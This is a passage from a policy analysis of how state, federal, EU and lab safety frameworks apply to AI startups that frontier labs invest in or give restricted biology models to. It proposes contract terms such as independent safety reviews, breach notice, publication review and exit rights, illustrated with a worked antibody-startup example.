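The bills would place their main duties on developers of frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would change little for a startup that receives a lab's model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Its effect on labs' ties to startups would depend on whether giving a model to one partner counts as a release.

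The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would probably matter most to startups. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a lab's AI agent broke into another company's systems while working for a startup, the company that was broken into might have a claim against the lab. The draft would help less if someone at the startup deliberately used the model to cause harm.

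Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, is a proposal for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to the lab's own AI research, so it wouldn't obviously stop a biology startup from using the model in the meantime.

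None of these four proposals is known to count a lab's minority stakes or require the lab to disclose its partnerships. A final law could do either, because its definitions would matter more than the sponsors' summaries.

### What labs' frameworks cover

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and the RAISE Act will do the same from January. This partly answers the complaint that labs can ignore their promises. But the fine applies only to what a lab has written down, so a lab that adds a strict rule about partners risks a penalty it could avoid by leaving partners out. Labs can also change their frameworks if they publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

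METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found nine elements that many of them share, including tests for dangerous capabilities and conditions for stopping a release. None of the nine concerns investments, credits or the choice of partners. This section describes the versions METR listed in December 2025: Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2, Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and Microsoft's original framework. Anthropic published a rewritten policy in February 2026, so its older promises may no longer apply.

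Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework contained the clearest rules on partners. Before giving trusted users a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic had to set criteria and show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. It also had to document how a model would meet its safety and security standards on a partner's systems. This requirement matters in cases like the Pentagon's use of Claude, where Anthropic could neither see the prompts nor change the model after delivery.

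OpenAI's framework lists trust-based access among its possible safeguards, so OpenAI may give a vetted group a model that would be too risky to release to everyone. It also calls for a reassessment if OpenAI significantly changes how a model is available, for example by letting customers fine-tune it. The framework doesn't set out detailed conditions for partners. The conditions for GPT-Rosalind, including the free access under Rosalind Biodefense, are in separate access terms, which OpenAI can change without amending the framework.

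Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before it launches a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. This should protect partners as well as the public, but it's unclear whether "launch" covers giving an early version to only one company. Microsoft's framework allows a phased release in which trusted users try a model first. The main purpose is to learn how the model behaves, and the framework doesn't require a detailed review of what each user will do with the results.

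In all four frameworks, the companies promise to protect their own model weights. Only Anthropic's plainly addressed a partner's environment. The others' general promises could still cover weights on a partner's servers, because those are the same weights. But if a startup downloads a lab's openly available model, the lab can no longer keep those weights secret.

The frameworks' tests may also miss what a partner adds. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to create known threats, but the scientists at a biosecurity startup aren't novices. The next threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help if connected to laboratory equipment. Red Queen Bio builds its work around automated laboratories, so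 OpenAI would need to know what such equipment can do before ruling out the second danger.

None of the four frameworks appears to mention stakes in startups. If OpenAI invested in a company training its own biological model, OpenAI's framework wouldn't require anyone to test that model, because OpenAI hadn't developed it. The model could also be far too small for the state laws to cover. According to METR, the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, does call for new safety measures for specialised biological design tools, though G42 itself would need to manage these tools.

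### The answers side by side

In the table, "excluded" means the text expressly leaves something out. "Not mentioned" means the text has no specific rule, though its general wording might still apply.

| Text | Who bears the duty | Affiliates and minority stakes | A model given only to a partner | Disclosure of partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Affiliates' revenue counts; an ordinary minority stake doesn't | Covered; access mainly for developing or evaluating the model is excluded | Not mentioned |
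| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same | The same | Large owners of the lab; its holdings aren't mentioned |
| EU AI Act and code | The model's provider | Not mentioned | Covered if supplied commercially in the EU; research before that is excluded | Not mentioned, but the lab must inform companies that build on its model |
| Federal bills and Amodei's plan, none of them law | Mainly frontier developers | No known rule | Depends on the final definitions | No known rule |
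| Anthropic's framework, version 2.2 | Anthropic, for its own models | Not mentioned | Covered, with conditions for trusted users and partners' systems | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | OpenAI, for its own models | Not mentioned | Covered in general terms; vetted access is a possible safeguard | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | Google DeepMind, for its own models | Not mentioned | Safety case before an external launch; access for one partner isn't mentioned | Not mentioned |
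| Microsoft's framework | Microsoft, for its own models | Not mentioned | Early release to trusted users allowed | Not mentioned |

### Should the rules follow the model's developer?

There are good reasons to put most of the duties on the developer. A lab knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training, so it can tell whether the law applies. It also has the staff to test for dangerous capabilities, while some startups have fewer employees than a lab's testing team. Fixing a problem in a model protects everyone who uses it. If a thousand startups built products on that model and each wrote its own safety report, the reports would mostly repeat each other.

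California's legislators wanted to deal with the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The European Commission gives a similar reason for its high fine-tuning threshold, which lets most companies adapt a model without taking on a provider's duties.

Critics can reply that a startup may create a risk that the lab never tested for. For example, a lab might give an antibody startup a model that refuses fewer requests. The startup might then fine-tune it on unpublished results about how viruses escape antibodies, connect it to an automated laboratory and store its findings with an outside host. Under California's and New York's laws, the lab would have deployed a model and would have to manage the catastrophic risks of doing so, but the startup would have no duties. The startup would also have used far too little computing to become a provider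 under the AI Act.

The lab's duties help, but they may not cover the real danger. Its risk assessment could discuss trusted users in general without examining this startup's data or equipment. If an intruder copied the findings, nobody would have to report the theft to the AI regulators, because the stolen files aren't model weights. SB 53's preamble recognizes part of the problem, stating that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation. But that passage is about companies that develop models, and the antibody startup has only adapted one.

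The critics are right about the gap, but giving every startup a lab's duties would be a bad way to close it, because most startups that fine-tune a model do nothing dangerous. It would be better to keep the duty on the lab and require closer vetting of the few partners that combine a restricted model with sensitive data or equipment. The lab already vets these partners, so it could give a regulator a short confidential list of them and explain what it checked.

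New York may not need a new law to ask for this. The RAISE Act requires a developer's disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could try adding a question about partners to the form. A lab might object that the legislature meant the form to identify a developer and its owners, and a court could agree. DIGIT would have a stronger case if it asked only about partners with restricted models in fields such as biology, where the link to catastrophic risk is clear.

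## Writing terms that cover what the rules leave out

A contract between a lab and a startup can create duties that the law does not. Its main weakness is that normally only the two companies can enforce it. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard services agreement expressly gives outsiders no rights, so someone harmed by a startup's work could not sue under it.

Outside parties can still make a promise harder to break. A co-investor can withhold its money until both companies have signed the terms, and a government can make the terms a condition of a grant. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise. If a lab writes its rules on partners into its safety framework, California's attorney general can enforce them.

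### What a lab's standard terms already cover

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains an addendum for vetted organisations that use its mainline models for biology. These organisations may use the models only for approved purposes and must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary to protect its services or business. It can also change the terms by posting new ones online.

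A lab needs to be able to cut off a dangerous user quickly. But these duties fall almost entirely on the startup, which gets little protection from the lab's mistakes if it signs the addendum unchanged.

### Reviewing the danger as well as the conflict

Directors with no conflict of interest can approve an investment without checking whether the research is safe, so the investment agreement could require a separate review. A biologist with no interest in either company would examine the planned research, the list of people who would see the results and the plans for storing them. The lab's directors would have to read the biologist's report before completing the investment, and record their reasons if they rejected its advice.

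Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose something similar for AI developers themselves. They want state corporate law to require a board committee of three independent AI safety experts, modelled partly on the audit committees of listed companies. They accept that the committee would use money that young companies need to build models. The committee could demand a review of each investment a lab makes in a sensitive field, but its AI safety experts would still need a biologist's help to judge a virus experiment.

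A lab's own committee may also give way under commercial pressure. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately put financial interests ahead of their public missions. It therefore helps if the startup's other investors must approve the reviewer and can refuse to complete the round without a report.

A ten-day review at $3,000 a day would cost $30,000, or 0.25% of a $12 million investment. The bigger problem is that the report goes out of date when the research changes, after the investors have already paid. The contract should require another review before the startup begins work on a new family of viruses or connects a model to automated laboratory equipment.

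### Limiting which models and data a partner may use

For a restricted model, contract terms replace some of the software safeguards that apply to ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customers and doesn't use automated monitors to block dangerous answers as the model produces them. It can narrow or withdraw access if it finds that a customer's use doesn't match the approved purpose.

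That only works if the approved purpose is narrow. "Medical-countermeasure development", one of the purposes in OpenAI's biology addendum, could cover both designing an antibody and listing every mutation that would let a virus escape it. A better term would name the projects, the users, the sensitive datasets and any equipment that the startup may connect to the model. OpenAI's *Request access* already asks GPT-Rosalind customers to name someone accountable for safety.

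NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that developers match the level of access to the risk of the tool and check that each user is legitimate. It wants them to apply transparent and consistent criteria, which would also make it harder for a lab to favour startups it partly owns.

The contract should also limit how the lab uses the startup's data. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer owns the model's output, and OpenAI may not train on the customer's content without permission. But OpenAI may use "feedback" without restriction. A scientist who explains why the model made a mistake about a virus could reveal a sensitive finding, so the contract should exclude research results from the definition of feedback. It should also keep those results from the lab's investment and product teams.

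Anthropic offers a technical precedent for doing safety checks without holding the customer's data. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system that keeps the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls.

A lab can enforce these limits by suspending access, while the startup would usually have to start a legal dispute to enforce them. The main drawback is that scientists have to wait for approval whenever they want to try something new. If approval takes weeks, they may switch to an open model that nobody monitors, so the lab should have to answer within a fixed time, perhaps five working days.

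### Keeping the option to leave

OpenAI's 2025 agreement doesn't make OpenAI the customer's only supplier. But under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, unused credits normally expire after a year, and customers can't transfer them. A startup with $1.5 million in credits would have to use an average of $125,000 a month to avoid losing any. The startup therefore has a reason to move as much work as possible to OpenAI's models, which makes it harder to switch suppliers later. Credits that lasted three years would reduce the pressure to move so much work.

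The 2025 agreement also bans customers from using a model's output to develop AI that competes with OpenAI's products. It makes exceptions for some private classification tools and for OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Since OpenAI now sells biology models, an antibody startup should get written permission before it trains its own protein model on output from OpenAI's models.

The EU's DORA rules for financial firms are a useful precedent for an orderly exit. A bank's contract with a technology supplier must provide for the return of the bank's data in an accessible format, even if the supplier becomes insolvent. For an important service, the supplier must also keep providing it during a transition period. A bank can insist on these terms because the law requires them, but a startup has to bargain for them, preferably before it depends on the lab.

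Even a good exit clause fails if no other supplier will accept the startup. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed dual-use work such as virology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. Anthropic promised vetted researchers fuller access, and later announced a biology access programme developed with the US government. A startup that OpenAI has approved may therefore have to go through vetting again elsewhere. It could apply for access early and test its product on a second model twice a year. If each test takes two engineers half a month, at $20,000 each per month, testing costs $40,000 a year.

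### Notice and audits in both directions

OpenAI requires its biology customers to report a problem within 24 hours. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI promises to notify customers of a breach "without undue delay", but only if the breach involves personal data, which a file showing where antibodies fail does not contain. The main text of the 2025 services agreement protects such files as confidential information, but sets no deadline for OpenAI to tell the customer if they are stolen.

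A two-way term would require each company to tell the other within 24 hours of learning about a theft or misuse that affects the other's models or data. It should also cover breaches at subcontractors. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, so the term should allow incomplete notices and require a full account later.

The contract should also let either company warn regulators and people at risk. OpenAI's 2025 agreement bars both parties from making public statements about their relationship without permission. Its confidentiality clause exempts disclosures that the law requires, but a voluntary report to New York's AI office might not qualify.

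OpenAI promises customers a copy of its latest independent security report once a year, on request. DORA goes further for important services by giving banks and their regulators the right to inspect the supplier. A lab couldn't host inspections by thousands of startups, but one independent auditor could check the lab's platform for all of them and visit the few startups with dangerous data. The lab should pay, because even a $40,000 audit is expensive for a company with ten employees.

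These duties offer little protection if a lab owes nothing for breaking them. The 2025 agreement generally limits each party's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which could be zero for a startup using free credits. ConductAtlas' archive page on the January 2026 version, *OpenAI Business Terms*, describes the same limit. Customers get even less protection when they use previews, because OpenAI's *Service terms* don't warrant that their content will be secure there. OpenAI calls GPT-Rosalind a research preview.

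A startup with dangerous data could ask a lab to accept a fixed minimum liability for a breach, such as $5 million. Labs have reason to resist because one breach affecting 200 customers with that term could cost $1 billion. They might accept it for a few partners in sensitive fields, with insurance to cover it.

### Deciding whether to publish

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program encourages teams to share findings early and gives priority to projects with a clear plan for doing so. Early sharing is more appropriate for a tool that forecasts outbreaks than for a list of mutations that evade existing antibodies. The application has a section on responsible use and biosecurity, but the programme's description includes no procedure for withholding a dangerous result.

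The contract could list the kinds of findings that need review, such as ways to make a virus resist treatment. A reviewer employed by neither company would then have 30 days to decide whether the startup should publish the finding, leave out some details or share it only with vetted vaccine makers. The lab could comment on the danger, but couldn't block a result for making its model look bad. To discourage excessive secrecy, the reviewer could publish the number of findings withheld each year.

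Supporters of faster access would object that this slows defensive work. OpenAI has given GPT-Rosalind to CEPI, an international coalition that wants vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat. A 30-day review would use almost a third of that time, so the term needs an emergency route that takes perhaps 48 hours. Either company could ask a court to stop a publication that broke the agreement, but a court order can't undo the disclosure once a paper is online.

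### When the tie ends

Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer's rights end immediately on termination, and OpenAI normally deletes the customer's content within 30 days. The data addendum lets the customer choose whether OpenAI returns or deletes personal data, but not other content. A startup could therefore lose research results that it kept only on OpenAI's platform.

A better contract would separate access to the model from access to the startup's own data. The lab could immediately cut off a startup it suspected of misuse, but would still have to give the startup a usable copy of its files. If the contract ended in the ordinary way, the startup would also get 90 more days of service at the old price. The lab would then confirm in writing that it had deleted its copies, except for any sealed evidence an investigator needed.

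The lab may still own shares after access ends. Its right to see financial information can continue, but it no longer has a safety reason to see research plans.

If the startup goes bankrupt, its dangerous files become assets that its creditors may want to sell. The contract could name a government laboratory or university to take the files or supervise their destruction. The startup would have to pay for this in advance, since it would have no money left by then. This term could still fail, because a bankruptcy court might refuse to give away something valuable.

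### Registers and duties for affiliates

There doesn't appear to be a detailed public proposal for a register of labs' stakes in startups, or for making a lab responsible for the safety of every startup it partly owns. The closest are New York's requirement that labs identify their large owners and Ball and Ramakrishnan's plan to regulate large developers as whole companies.

American drug companies already tell the federal government what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the information. It can wait up to four years to publish some payments for research on new products, which helps protect trade secrets. A similar register could list a lab's shares in startups, large gifts of credits and joint research agreements. The lab should do the reporting because it can file one list for hundreds of startups, while small companies would struggle with the paperwork.

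The register should leave out startups with restricted access in sensitive fields, since a public list of startups with dangerous biological data would help hackers. Labs could report those partners confidentially to a regulator. A register would still show only that a tie exists, and it would miss executives' personal holdings unless the law required labs to collect them.

Wider duties on affiliates are harder to justify. A lab with 5% of a startup can't order it to improve its security, and a lab liable for everything the startup did might stop investing. ICLE's *AI Partnerships and Competition* argues that partnerships with large technology firms often help AI startups get the money and infrastructure they need to grow. That paper is about competition, but a broad safety duty could reduce that support. It would be fairer to make the lab responsible for what it controls, including who it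 gives a restricted model to and how it stores their data.

### A worked example

Suppose an American startup designs antibodies on computers and has outside laboratories test them. It raises $20 million at a post-money valuation of $60 million. A frontier AI lab supplies $12 million of the round and gets 20% of the company. The AI lab also gives the startup $1.5 million in free credits and access to a restricted biology model, and hosts the startup's research data. One of the AI lab's directors already owns shares in the startup.

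Assume that the lab is a Delaware corporation that California treats as a large frontier developer, and that it uses terms like OpenAI's.

| Element | Rule that applies and what it requires | What it leaves uncovered | Term to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $20 million round | Securities law: the startup normally files a short notice, which needn't name the lab. The deal is too small for an American merger filing | Whether the research is safe | Independent safety review before closing and after major changes |
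| The director's shares | Delaware law: informed approval by directors with no interest protects the deal from challenge | The director's influence on later decisions about access or safety | The director stays out of all decisions about the startup, and both boards know about the shares |
| The credits | No special rule; the lab's credit terms apply | Expiry after a year and growing dependence | Three-year expiry, no exclusivity and a right to leave |
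| The restricted model | California's SB 53: the lab must report on the model, follow its framework and report certain incidents | The startup's own conduct, and what its data adds to the model | Named projects, users, datasets and equipment |
| Data on the lab's platform | Breach laws: notice to people whose personal information leaks | Theft of dangerous research results | Notice within 24 hours both ways, and a minimum liability |
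| Designs on a computer | No biology rule, if the startup has no federal money | Who may see or publish them, and what happens in bankruptcy | Publication review and a plan for the files |
| Work with listed pathogens, or trials in people | Select-agent and drug rules: registration or official permission | Little that concerns the tie | None needed for the regulated work itself |

The lab has most of the bargaining power because it supplies 60% of the money as well as the model. The investors supplying the other $8 million have the best chance of getting these terms, since a serious leak could destroy the value of their shares. If publication reviews cost $10,000, then the safety review, tests of a second model, an audit and the publication reviews cost a total of $120,000 in the first year. That is 0.6% of the money raised, or the cost of one engineer for six months.

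Eight months after the deal, an intruder breaks into the lab's platform and copies a list of mutations that defeat the startup's antibodies. Neither the breach laws nor SB 53 requires notice, because the list contains no personal data or model weights. Under the standard terms, the lab has no fixed deadline for telling the startup, and may owe it nothing because the startup used free credits.

With the added terms, the lab must tell the startup within a day of discovering the theft. The startup can then change its passwords and ask the publication reviewer which vaccine makers and officials to warn. Nothing in the terms can get the list back, but the people best placed to prepare a defence would hear about the theft in time to act.

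Two years later, the lab launches its own antibody design service and the startup decides to leave. The startup gets its data back and has 90 days to move to the second model it has been testing. The lab keeps its shares but can no longer see the startup's research plans.

#### If the startup is British

The lab's 20% stake would be below Britain's 25% threshold for compulsory approval, though the same $12 million would buy more than 25% at a valuation below $48 million. If ministers called in the deal for review anyway, they could impose and enforce some of the security terms themselves.

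The laboratories that test the antibodies might need official consent under Britain's rules on genetic modification. But neither those rules nor British data protection law would cover theft of the mutation list from the lab's platform.

The added terms would complicate the contracts. OpenAI's 2025 agreement applied Irish law to British customers, while its data addendum applies English law to the clauses on transferring British personal data abroad, so one breach could lead to arguments under two legal systems. The startup should ask for the added terms to follow English law.

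It would also face a greater risk of suddenly losing the model. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Disables Advanced Models Over U.S. Export Controls* reported that a US government directive had required Anthropic to suspend access to its advanced models for foreign nationals, including its own employees. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* refers to the ban's end. No contract can override such an order, so the startup could keep a current copy of its data in Britain, along with an open model it has already tested.

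#### If it also fine-tunes and resells the model

Suppose the British startup fine-tunes the model on its antibody results and sells the new version to 50 drug companies. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let customers build products on its models, but not resell access to their accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that an organisation's approval for GPT-Rosalind also determines which workspaces and products it may use. The startup would need the lab's written permission for the new product and its users.

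The startup's fine-tuning would normally use too little computing power to give it the duties of a frontier developer in California or of a provider in the EU. Unless the startup sold the product in the EU despite a clear ban in its contract, the lab would keep most of the legal duties while knowing less about who was using its model.

The startup would also take on more financial risk. OpenAI's biology addendum requires the customer to cover third parties' claims when someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms, and the 2025 agreement sets no limit on those payments. If this lab used the same terms, one drug company's misuse could bankrupt the startup. The startup should negotiate a limit, buy insurance and make each buyer responsible for its own conduct.

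The startup would also have to vet its buyers to the lab's standard, hold them to the same approved purposes and make them report misuse quickly enough for the startup to warn the lab. If one buyer broke the rules and the lab suspended the startup's whole account, the other 49 would lose the service. The contract should therefore let the lab block a single buyer, which requires labelling each buyer's requests. Codes would work better than company names, which would reveal the startup's customers to a lab that now sells a competing service.
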